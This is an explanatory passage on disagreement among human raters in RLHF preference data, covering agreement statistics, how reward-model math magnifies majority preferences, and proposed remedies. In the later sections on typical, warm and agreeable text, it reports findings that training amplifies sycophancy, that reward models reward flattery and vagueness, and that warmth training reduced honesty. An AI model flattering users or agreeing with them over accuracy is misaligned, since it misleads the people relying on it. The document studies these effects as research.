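For creative writing, the figures vary even more. In the depth study, alpha for the overall choice was 0.04. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, found far more agreement when three professional raters compared 500 pairs of stories. In each pair, one story came from a small language model and the other from the same model after training meant to improve its writing. Fleiss' kappa for which story was better overall was 0.548. Any two raters agreed on 76.8% to 84.8% of pairs, and all three agreed on 70.8%.

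The raters chose the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. With that shared preference alone, they would have agreed on only about 58% of pairs, so they must also have often agreed on which pairs were exceptions. The published kappa seems to be calculated from which model's story each rater chose. If it were calculated from the chosen story's position, like the depth study's kappa of 0.04, it would be about 0.61.

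Training may have changed the small model's stories so much that the better one was usually obvious, whereas the depth study compared stories that were closer in quality. Professional raters may also share more standards than undergraduates. The studies differ in both respects, so neither explanation can be ruled out.

### Why raters disagree

Zhang and colleagues studied pairs on which raters preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. These made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Three of the researchers labelled the causes of disagreement in 50 such pairs from each collection, and a pair could have several causes. The main ones were:

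| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Different readings of the request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors that raters missed or weighed differently | 14% | 24% |
| Level of difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Which of two refusals was better | 20% | 0% |

Different readings of the request therefore contributed to the disagreement in about one disputed pair in five. One prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database program. Both answers were reasonable ways to do this. One described itself as robust and scalable, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input.

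There is no category for different readings of an answer. Such disagreements may be rare, since most answers to general requests are explanations with a plain meaning, but some could be classified as aesthetic taste. If one rater takes the bean poem for a clever parody and another for a failed imitation, their different readings will look like different tastes. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, does count ambiguous text as a cause, alongside unclear tasks and differences between raters.

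The percentages are rough. If they describe the 50 pairs, 20% is ten pairs, and the true share could be from about 11% to 33%. The researchers also used their own judgement to assign the causes, and they agreed moderately on the full set of causes for a pair (a kappa of just under 0.6). Deciding that length caused a particular disagreement takes some guesswork, because raters also agree on many pairs that contain one long answer and one short one.

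Raters' explanations are more direct evidence. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), native Arabic speakers scored chatbot answers from 1 to 5 for cultural appropriateness and explained their scores. Each of the 50 most disputed answers received both a 1 and a 5. In almost every case, both raters gave coherent reasons but applied different criteria. Without the explanations, a researcher might have attributed these disagreements to carelessness. These were the most extreme cases in the collection, however, and milder disagreements may not follow the same pattern.

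### Asking the same person twice

Few collections include repeated choices, which would help separate firm differences of opinion from wavering. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which ten people compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, they judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

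| First choice | Same answer preferred again |
|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

It makes sense that people would stick to strong preferences more often than weak ones, but with so few comparisons the difference could easily be due to chance. Some people who changed their choice may also have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other answer.

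Ignoring ties, suppose each person has a settled favourite in every pair and picks it with the same probability each time. To produce the 68%, that probability would have to be 0.8, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two people with exactly the same favourites would then agree only 68% of the time, which is the highest agreement possible given this inconsistency.

The raw agreement of about 63% in de Langis and colleagues' study is not far below this. The texts and people were different, so the comparison is only suggestive, but individual raters' inconsistency could account for much of the disagreement in preference data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes, not errors. Their evidence can't rule out inconsistency, since a rater with no firm view about length might also choose the long answer one day and the short one the next.

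### Whether there was a preference to record

Developers use preference data to train models, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the judgements used in RLHF don't express a preference the rater held before being asked. They draw on survey research from the 1960s, in which people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many had apparently answered only because they were asked.

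Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response. A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no preference. A constructed preference is one the rater forms on the spot from whatever seems important, so it may change with the wording or the order of the answers. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the task or from the rater misreading it. Only the fourth kind, a genuine preference, stays reasonably stable when the same person answers again.

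Ghafouri and colleagues take their main example from PRISM, a collection in which people scored chatbot answers. One person saw the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" three times, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points. They classified 57% of these as non-attitudes, 32% as constructed preferences, 9% as artifacts and 2% as genuine but unsettled preferences.

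These percentages describe only inconsistent answers. In a wider set of 683 pairs of scores for identical or very similar content, about 80% differed by less than 15 points. The classification also depends partly on the subject of the conversation. Inconsistent scores for a greeting count as non-attitudes because a greeting gives people little to have a preference about, while those for a political answer usually count as constructed preferences. The two can't be distinguished from the scores alone. Someone who doesn't know what score to give a greeting might still reliably prefer it to a rude one.

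Ghafouri and colleagues also give evidence that inconsistency isn't harmless noise. In PluriHarms, a collection of ratings of how harmful prompts are, the less consistent raters gave lower harm scores on average. Excluding these raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't show that the consistent raters had more genuine views, because a person who gives nearly everything a score close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

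They accept that many choices between clearly better and worse answers probably reflect stable preferences, and that choosing one answer in 75% of contexts shows a weak preference that developers can reasonably use. So they disagree with common practice mostly about how many responses fall short of this, especially on questions of value, and whether developers should check before training on them.

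*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when someone changes their choice. Fifty people each chose the better of two chatbot answers in 20 trials. In four of the trials, the next page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and asked them to explain why it was better. Participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. One person chose an answer explaining that the "morning star" was the planet Venus, then praised the rejected answer as specific and accurate, although it called Lucifer a planet.

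This is a good reason to distrust explanations that people write after choosing, but it is weaker evidence that the choices were arbitrary. People may forget which of two unfamiliar texts they picked, or assume that the page shows their choice correctly, and still make the same choice if they see both again. Some of the explanations fitted the original choice better than the swapped one. Asking people to repeat their choices would have been a more direct test, but Wu did not do this.

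### What pooled choices can predict

Unreliable choices, like unreliable scores, can still be useful in large numbers. If each reader has a 60% chance of choosing the more popular of two stories, the majority of 11 readers will choose it about 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 readers about 98%. But pooling can't produce a winner where readers are evenly split, and it strengthens any bias they share, such as a liking for longer answers.

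Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, shows how pooled results can be stable when individual choices are not. Two experts and two ordinary crowdworkers rated each pair of answers in MultiPref. The experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs, counting cases where only one called a tie. Even on pairs where the two experts agreed and the two crowdworkers agreed, the groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Yet both groups' choices ranked the six language models that wrote the answers in the same order.

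That was partly luck. Jha estimates that switching from one group to the other had a 28% chance of changing the order of the six models. For ten models spread evenly over the same range of quality, the chance would be 86%. The pooled choices can separate only models that differ clearly.

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that pooled preferences for stories are predictable too. The preferences were votes on a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to prompts. Reward models trained on 43,827 pairs of these stories picked the one with more votes in 78% of 2,480 new pairs. The best language model without this training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so in 73% of pairs, and small models without it did so in 58% to 66%. These figures would be close to 50% if votes were unrelated to the stories. The models without this training all date from 2025 or earlier, so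 newer ones may do better.

Fein and colleagues used only pairs in which both stories had at least 10 votes and the winner led by at least 25% of its own vote total. The winner also had to be the later of the two, so that it couldn't have won just by having more time to collect votes. They balanced the pairs so that the longer story won about half the time.

Leaving out close pairs makes prediction easier. Suppose a model correctly predicts readers' choices in 85% of clear pairs and 55% of close ones. The same model would score 70% on an equal mix of the two, but 85% without the close pairs. The 78% is therefore not an estimate of how often the model would predict one reader's choice between any two stories.

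Some of the remaining pairs may still have no real winner. A story with 14 votes can count as better than one with 10, but if 24 people tossed coins to choose between them, the split would be at least that uneven more than half the time. Votes on Reddit are also not choices between two stories, since a voter may have read only one. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that humour, timing and an author's reputation affect votes.

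They also tested a trained model on new readers. For each of 40 prompts, the model picked the best and worst of 64 machine-written stories. Groups of 10 to 13 people then compared the two and chose the model's top pick 56.4% of the time. Group majorities may have favoured it more often, but 56.4% is still a small lead for the story ranked best of 64 over the one ranked worst.

The trained model also did poorly on most other collections of writing preferences. Its accuracy was 67% on one and between 47% and 54% on four others, including one based on the stories that experts had judged with the fourteen tests of creativity. Reddit votes apparently reflect a fairly consistent taste that doesn't carry over well to other readers and kinds of text.

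*Beyond Correctness* (2025) uses a different method to select pairs of texts. Trained raters scored creative texts in English and Chinese, and a pair qualified only if at least two of three raters favoured the same text. After the researchers removed texts with obvious mistakes, four standard reward models picked the favoured text only 52.7% of the time on average. A model that wrote out its reasoning before choosing reached 81.8% on the English pairs, although two similar models reached only 57% and 63%.

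The low average is consistent with the 78% in LitBench. Fein and colleagues trained their models on tens of thousands of votes from the same forum, whereas these four reward models had no training on the preferences of the raters whose choices they were used to predict.

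## What a reward model learns when raters disagree

Most reward models turn raters' choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every text a score and assumes that the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one text to the other:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

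This is the logistic function. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and the chance approaches 100% as the gap grows. Rearranged, the formula gives the gap that a reward model should learn from a given split:

score gap = ln(share who prefer A / share who prefer B)

Suppose raters compare chatbot answers about a poem. If 90% prefer the warmer of two answers, the gap between the two answers' scores is ln 9, or about 2.20. If 60% prefer an answer that reads the poem as sincere and 40% prefer one that reads it as ironic, the gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The 40% only make the gap smaller. The model would learn the same gap if all the raters read the poem the same way but split 60/40 because one answer was only slightly better written.

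### How training magnifies a majority

Developers then train the language model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. The strength of the penalty is called β. If training reaches its optimum,

trained probability ∝ starting probability × exp(score / β)

With two answers that start out equally likely, the trained model's odds are the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β.

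| Raters' split | Score gap | Trained odds, β = 1 | Trained odds, β = 0.2 | Trained odds, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–10 for the warmer answer | 2.20 | 9 to 1 | about 59,000 to 1 | about 3.5 billion to 1 |
| 60–40 for the sincere reading | 0.41 | 1.5 to 1 | 7.6 to 1 | 58 to 1 |

Although 40% of raters favor the ironic reading, it appears in only about 12% of answers at β = 0.2 and in fewer than 2% at β = 0.1. Warmth, which raters agree on, also outweighs the disputed choice of reading. If the scores for the two traits are added together, a warm answer with the ironic reading is favored 7,776 to 1 over a cool answer with the sincere reading at β = 0.2.

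Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive the same result and put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, so 0.2 is a mild setting. In their example, when raters split 80–20, a model trained at β = 0.1 gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. With no penalty, even the 51–49 split in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) would lead a model to give only the majority's answer.

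These calculated figures assume that the reward model has learned the vote shares exactly and that training reaches its optimum. Real training usually stops earlier. The results also depend on how often the original model gave each reading. If it gave the ironic reading ten times as often as the sincere one, it would still give the ironic reading in about 57% of answers after training at β = 0.2.

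### Whether trained models behave this way

Trained models repeat themselves. Slocum and colleagues trained a small open model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model but has the same theoretical optimum. When asked for a hundred two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member, the model often gave the doctor the same name and the same relationship to the patient. DPO also made the model more overconfident on multiple-choice questions. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models asked to choose evenly among several options gave the same option in more than 94% of calls.

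Preference data may not cause most of this loss of variety. Before preference training, developers usually put a model through supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate example answers. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of open models through both stages and collected 1,389 very short stories. They measured how predictable each story was to a model from the other family. After fine-tuning, stories were 9.2% less surprising per token (a word or part of a word) in one family and 24.9% less in the other. After direct preference optimization (DPO), the preference-training stage, the figures were 7.0% and 24.0%. By this measure, the loss of variety came before the models were trained on any preference pairs.

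*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu that seems to conflict with this result. In that study, fine-tuning preserved diversity but DPO reduced it, until the answers to between 40% and 79% of TruthfulQA questions all had the same meaning. The two results may be compatible, because Liu's concerns the range of meanings and the earlier one concerns predictable wording. But TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, so a single meaning is often desirable there.

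None of these experiments compared the share of raters who favoured a reading with how often the trained model gave it. They support the prediction that variety shrinks, but they don't test the exponent.

### Typical, warm and agreeable text

Raters may also share a taste for familiar text, which would narrow a model's writing even if they agreed about everything else. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested for this taste on 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, the forerunner of HelpSteer2. The answers in each pair had the same correctness score. Raters tended to find the answer with more predictable wording more helpful, and this held with both of the language models the researchers used to measure predictability.

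If the score contains a bonus of α × ln(starting probability), the optimum becomes

trained probability ∝ starting probability^(1 + α/β) × exp(true value / β)

If the original model gives one of two equally good readings of a poem four times as often as the other, then with α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the exponent is 1.5 and training raises the odds from 4:1 to 8:1. The values of α estimated from HelpSteer were larger (0.57 and 0.65), but they describe the average probability per token, so they don't apply directly to a formula for whole answers. Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. The more predictable ones may have been clearer, which would have given raters a good reason to prefer them.

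The less typical answers survive training to some extent. When the researchers asked models for five responses with a probability for each, instead of one response, diversity in creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high. A user who asks for several readings may therefore get one that the model almost never gives when asked for only one.

Nik Khah and Bahreini found no clear sign that training on such data also makes a model favour predictable stories as a judge, when it is asked which of two stories is better. Their results are consistent with a shift of at most about five percentage points on the pairs that differed most in predictability. Training did make the judges more sensitive to length and to the order in which the stories were presented. It also made them unreliable when asked which story was "more creative". One judge preferred a story with its words scrambled to the original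 87% of the time. The models were small, with seven billion parameters, so stronger judges may behave differently.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on a million conversations with Meta's assistant, a tenth of which had "love" reactions from users. Its highest-scoring answers were often emotional, empathetic farewells, which closely resemble the warmer answer in the worked example. The model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so the researchers considered it useful only for tone and style.

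Rewarding warmth can make a model less accurate, though it doesn't always. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026), reinforcement learning for empathy made models more empathetic but worse at recalling facts and less honest about beliefs. When the researchers instead fine-tuned models on conversations rewritten to be warmer, much of the decline came from the conversations themselves rather than the warm rewriting.

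Raters also tend to favour answers that match the user's views, according to an analysis of existing preference data by Sharma and colleagues, summarised in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training increases such agreement if agreeable answers are overrepresented among the starting model's high-scoring answers. Even a slight bias could matter. If 55% of raters prefer an agreeable answer to an equally good one that corrects the user, the optimum at β = 0.1 favours the agreeable answer by 7.4 to 1.

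Some of reward models' preferences don't come from the majority of raters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) altered answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, more structured or fuller of jargon, and compared reward models' choices with people's. The mismatch was above 50% for vagueness and jargon but about 15% for structure, such as lists. A reward model can therefore exaggerate a weak preference, or learn one that raters don't have, and training a language model on its scores can then magnify that preference.

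### Keeping vote shares

The simplest remedy is to train the reward model on the share of raters who chose each answer instead of on the majority's choice. Suppose three raters judge each of many poems, and each rater has a 60% chance of choosing the sincere reading. The majority will then choose it 64.8% of the time. A reward model trained on the majority choices would learn a reward gap of 0.61 instead of 0.41, and the odds after training at β = 0.2 would be 21 to 1 instead of 7.6 to 1. Entering every vote separately works as well as entering the share, because both keep the information about disagreement that is lost when votes are merged into a majority choice.

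Vote shares preserve the size of the minority, as they do for emotion labels, but the training formula still magnifies the gap between majority and minority. Slocum and colleagues therefore split the formula's penalty into one part for moving away from the starting model and another for lack of variety, so that developers can ask for more variety directly. At one setting, the trained model reproduces the raters' shares, adjusted for the starting model's odds. In their tests, the new formula balanced variety and quality better than ordinary DPO with more random word choices, but the best results came from settings between the usual one and full proportionality.

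Another approach uses several reward functions. With five, three could score the sincere reading higher and two the ironic one, which reproduces the 60–40 split. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proves that a fairly small set of functions can approximately match the vote shares for every pair, and that the size of the set grows in inverse proportion to the error allowed. The functions need not correspond to actual people, so the set shows how many raters disagree but not who they are or why they disagree.

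### Scores with a variance

Instead of one score, a reward model can learn an average and a spread for each text. A poem that everyone finds passable and a poem that half of readers love and half hate could then have the same average but different spreads. In the Gaussian version of this model,

chance that a rater prefers A to B = Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(variance of A + variance of B))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that choices alone can't determine these quantities. If A and B have means of 2 and 1 and standard deviations of 1, a rater prefers A 76% of the time. Doubling all four numbers gives exactly the same 76%.

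One solution is to add two yes-or-no labels to each answer, one for whether it clears a low bar and one for whether it clears a high bar. Say the bars are at scores of 0 and 1. If an answer has an 84% chance of clearing the low bar and a 50% chance of clearing the high one, its mean score is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If the chances are 69% and 50%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

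Fang and colleagues tested the method on four collections with several ratings per pair. The table gives accuracy for two of them, always with the same small language model as the base. In most RewardBench pairs, one answer is clearly better, while PPE-Preference consists of ordinary human choices.

| Reward model | MultiPref, RewardBench | MultiPref, PPE-Preference | HelpSteer3, RewardBench | HelpSteer3, PPE-Preference |
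|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 75.9% | 57.1% | 77.7% | 60.3% |
| Bradley-Terry, vote shares | 71.7% | 59.3% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Gaussian, no bars | 73.2% | 57.7% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| Gaussian with two bars (labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash) | 80.4% | 58.2% | 83.8% | 61.4% |

The two bars helped most on RewardBench. The gains on human choices were small, and for MultiPref the plain model with vote shares did better. Training on vote shares also gave more realistic probabilities than training on majority labels. On PPE-Preference, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities was 0.236 for the MultiPref model trained on vote shares and 0.295 for the one trained on majorities. The majority model did worse than always predicting 50%, which would give 0.25.

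The comparison doesn't show that modelling the spread caused the improvement. The labels for the two bars came from an outside reward model or from LLM judges, and none of the other models in the table had this extra information. Each label came from a single outside score, so it contains no disagreement between people. The learned spread may partly reflect how hard the outside score was to predict.

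Fang and colleagues then used the reward models to select answers and to train models, and measured quality with another reward model. By this measure, models trained against the majority-label and plain Gaussian rewards soon got worse, while those trained against the two-bar rewards remained stable. When selecting the best of several answers, it helped to subtract a penalty for a large spread. This makes sense for avoiding errors, but it could be bad for interpretation, because it can favor a bland reading over a bold one that divides readers. If the penalty is one standard deviation, a bold reading with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 3, while a bland one with a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 4.

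### A probability for every score

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each answer a probability for every whole score from 1 to 9. The chance that answer A beats answer B is the chance that a score drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's. Unlike a Gaussian, such a distribution can have two peaks, which the researchers argue lets it represent raters who disagree.

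They trained models of four sizes on 130,000 examples. The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 68.5% on three benchmarks, compared with 66.2% for GPT-4o, the best of the earlier models they list. They left RewardBench out of this average because some of its material is known to have leaked into training data. The fairest comparison is with a Bradley-Terry model built on the same base, which scored between 1.1 and 2.1 percentage points lower on each benchmark. Adding labels of good, normal or bad for each answer reduced the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 10.6 to 5.2 percentage points.

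These gains in accuracy are modest but real. They aren't evidence that the model captures disagreement, because each training pair had a single named winner and the researchers didn't compare the shape of any predicted distribution with a set of human ratings. The training objective also pushes winners towards 9 and losers towards 1. In use, the model outputs the average of the distribution, so a poem with equal chances of an 8 and a 2 gets the same score as a poem certain to get a 5.

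### Raters, groups and traits

A separate reward model for each rater or group would preserve who prefers what. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) argues that a single reward can't represent groups with different preferences and ends up following the larger group. It proposes learning a reward for each group and training the language model for whichever group it serves worst. If 60% of readers want only the sincere reading and 40% only the ironic one, the model would learn to give each reading half the time.

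Grouping raters works better for political or cultural differences than for different readings of poems. People who find irony in one poem may take the next at face value, so a developer can't identify them as a group in advance. Modeling each rater separately avoids this problem but requires many ratings per person. Both approaches also depend on which answers raters see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that nearly all of one model's answers reflected values of self-expression, so raters had few chances to choose a more traditional answer. Similarly, raters can't choose an ironic reading if both answers treat the poem as sincere.

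Scoring traits separately preserves some of the reasons for a choice. The reward becomes a weighted sum of traits, and anyone can inspect the weights. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), researchers fitted such a model to choices that Google's Gemma made while following Anthropic's written principles for Claude. The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, although the principles discourage it. The researchers could prevent this by requiring the weights on undesirable traits to be zero or less, which would be hard with a single unexplained score.

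Trait scores would also help when raters agree about the traits but weigh them differently, but only if each rater has their own weights, since pooled weights average away those differences. If raters disagree about the trait itself, such as whether a poem is ironic, the trait score has the same problem as the overall score.

### Written critiques

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, trained reward models on raters' written reasons as well as their choices. Their main example is a request for short advertisements for a game called Tips. Human experts preferred the second of two answers because the first left out the game's name and broke the length limit. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the same answer but cited its emoji and its statement that it was under the limit, without checking the length. Its explanation matched none of the experts' four reasons, while that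 of the larger o3 matched three.

A language model matched the reward model's reasons to the human ones. The reward model received a reward only when its choice was right, in proportion to how well its reasons matched. The figures below are the share of human reasons that the reward model also gave.

| Training | General requests | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Choices only | 21.1% | 16.8% |
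| Choices and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

Training the reward model on choices alone made its reasons worse, and it increasingly praised one answer without comparing it with the other. Training on both choices and reasons helped a lot for general requests, but for creative writing it did little more than prevent the decline. Still, a language model trained with the improved reward scored 69.1% on the creative-writing part of a benchmark, compared with 62.0% for one trained with the choices-only reward. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because creative prompts often contain word limits and required elements, which a careful judge can check. If so, the gain has little to do with taste or interpretation.

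The method also discards disagreement twice. For the creative-writing test, three raters judged each of 350 examples, and the researchers removed the 41% on which the raters disagreed, leaving 207. Those removed examples could have shown whether written reasons help when readers disagree. Critiques can preserve a different reading only if the training method uses it, but during training a wrong choice sets the whole reward to zero, so even a well-argued case for the minority's choice gets no reward.

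### More than one acceptable answer

A forced choice always produces a winner, even if raters would have been happy with both answers. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had raters judge each answer separately instead. Twenty Malaysian participants judged answers to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. For each prompt, three participants marked each of three answers as acceptable or not and gave a short reason.

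For 79% of the prompts, at least two of the three answers had majority support, so a method that keeps one winner would drop at least one answer that most raters accepted. But raters accepted 65% of all answers, and that alone could explain the result. The last column below shows the result expected if they had accepted answers at random at that rate.

| Answers with majority support | Observed | Random acceptance |
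|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 2.3% |
| One | 19.6% | 17.2% |
| Two or three | 79.4% | 80.5% |

The 79% therefore shows that people accepted most answers, not that they agreed on which ones. Chua and colleagues' stricter test also provides little evidence of agreement, because two or more answers had unanimous support for 21.5% of prompts, compared with about 18% expected by chance.

The written reasons are better evidence. One prompt was about using Malay in a private company. All three raters accepted an answer with practical business advice, and two also accepted one that discussed the tension between national identity and company habits. A participant could reasonably want either answer. For 41% of the prompts, the top answers were tied, so any single winner would have been arbitrary. Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model, so their study covers what information is lost from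 the data but not how a trained model would behave.

### When following the majority is better

Some disagreement is error, and in those cases magnifying the majority is useful. If raters pick the correct answer to a factual question 80% of the time, a model that reproduced their shares would be wrong one time in five. Slocum and colleagues give this as a possible reason why full proportionality hurt quality in their experiments. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the collection they used, and much of that may have been noise. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* therefore recommends matching shares only where the answer depends on opinion. This seems right, but someone has to decide which questions those are, and with a poem, people may disagree about that too.

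Cost is a weaker objection to vote shares than it looks, because single ratings from varied raters can still teach a reward model that a certain kind of answer wins 60% of the time. With a budget of 30,000 ratings, a developer can have 30,000 pairs judged once or 10,000 pairs judged three times. Finding out whether a particular pair divides people requires repeated ratings, and three are too few to do it well, since three raters will be unanimous 28% of the time on a true 60–40 split.

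The hardest objection is that a model must still give each user one answer. If 60% of users want the sincere reading and 40% the ironic one, always giving the sincere reading satisfies 60% of them. Giving each reading in proportion to the share of users who want it satisfies only 52% (0.6² + 0.4²), and giving each half the time satisfies 50%. Varying the answer leaves the average user slightly worse off, so the case for variety has to rest on something else, such as its effect on a class of students who all ask the same model about the same poem. A single answer that sets out both readings is often better, as is a model that learns which kind of reading a user finds interesting. Both require training data that still records the minority reading.

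### Telling a different reading from a careless answer

A 60–40 vote can come from very different groups of raters. In these invented examples, raters judge whether a text is sincere or ironic, then judge it again some weeks later without remembering their first answer.

| Raters | First vote | Same choice the second time |
|---|---|---|
| 60% firmly choose sincere, 40% firmly choose ironic | 60–40 | 100% |
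| 20% firmly choose sincere, 80% guess | 60–40 | 60% |
| Everyone chooses sincere with a 60% chance | 60–40 | 52% |

A Bradley-Terry model learns the same reward gap, 0.41, from all three groups. Vote shares can't distinguish the groups, so a set of reward functions fitted to those shares can't either. The variance or distribution of scores can't distinguish them because guessing spreads ratings out just as real disagreement does.

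Models of individual raters can help distinguish carelessness from a different interpretation if the same people judge many texts, or the same text twice. A careless rater's choices are hard to predict from their earlier ones, whereas someone who often hears irony will be fairly predictable. Individual trait weights can also reveal a consistent difference in priorities. But a rater who always picks the longer answer without reading it is also consistent, so consistency alone doesn't prove that someone interprets the text differently.

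Of these remedies, only written critiques can show how a rater interpreted the text. A rater who quotes a line and explains why it sounds mocking has probably read the poem, and another person can check the quotation. The evidence is weaker if the rater wrote the reason after choosing, since people can defend choices they never made. Asking for the interpretation before showing the two answers would reduce this problem. Developers could ask this question for a few hundred disputed pairs instead of the whole collection, repeat it later, and use the results to estimate how much of the remaining disagreement is worth keeping.
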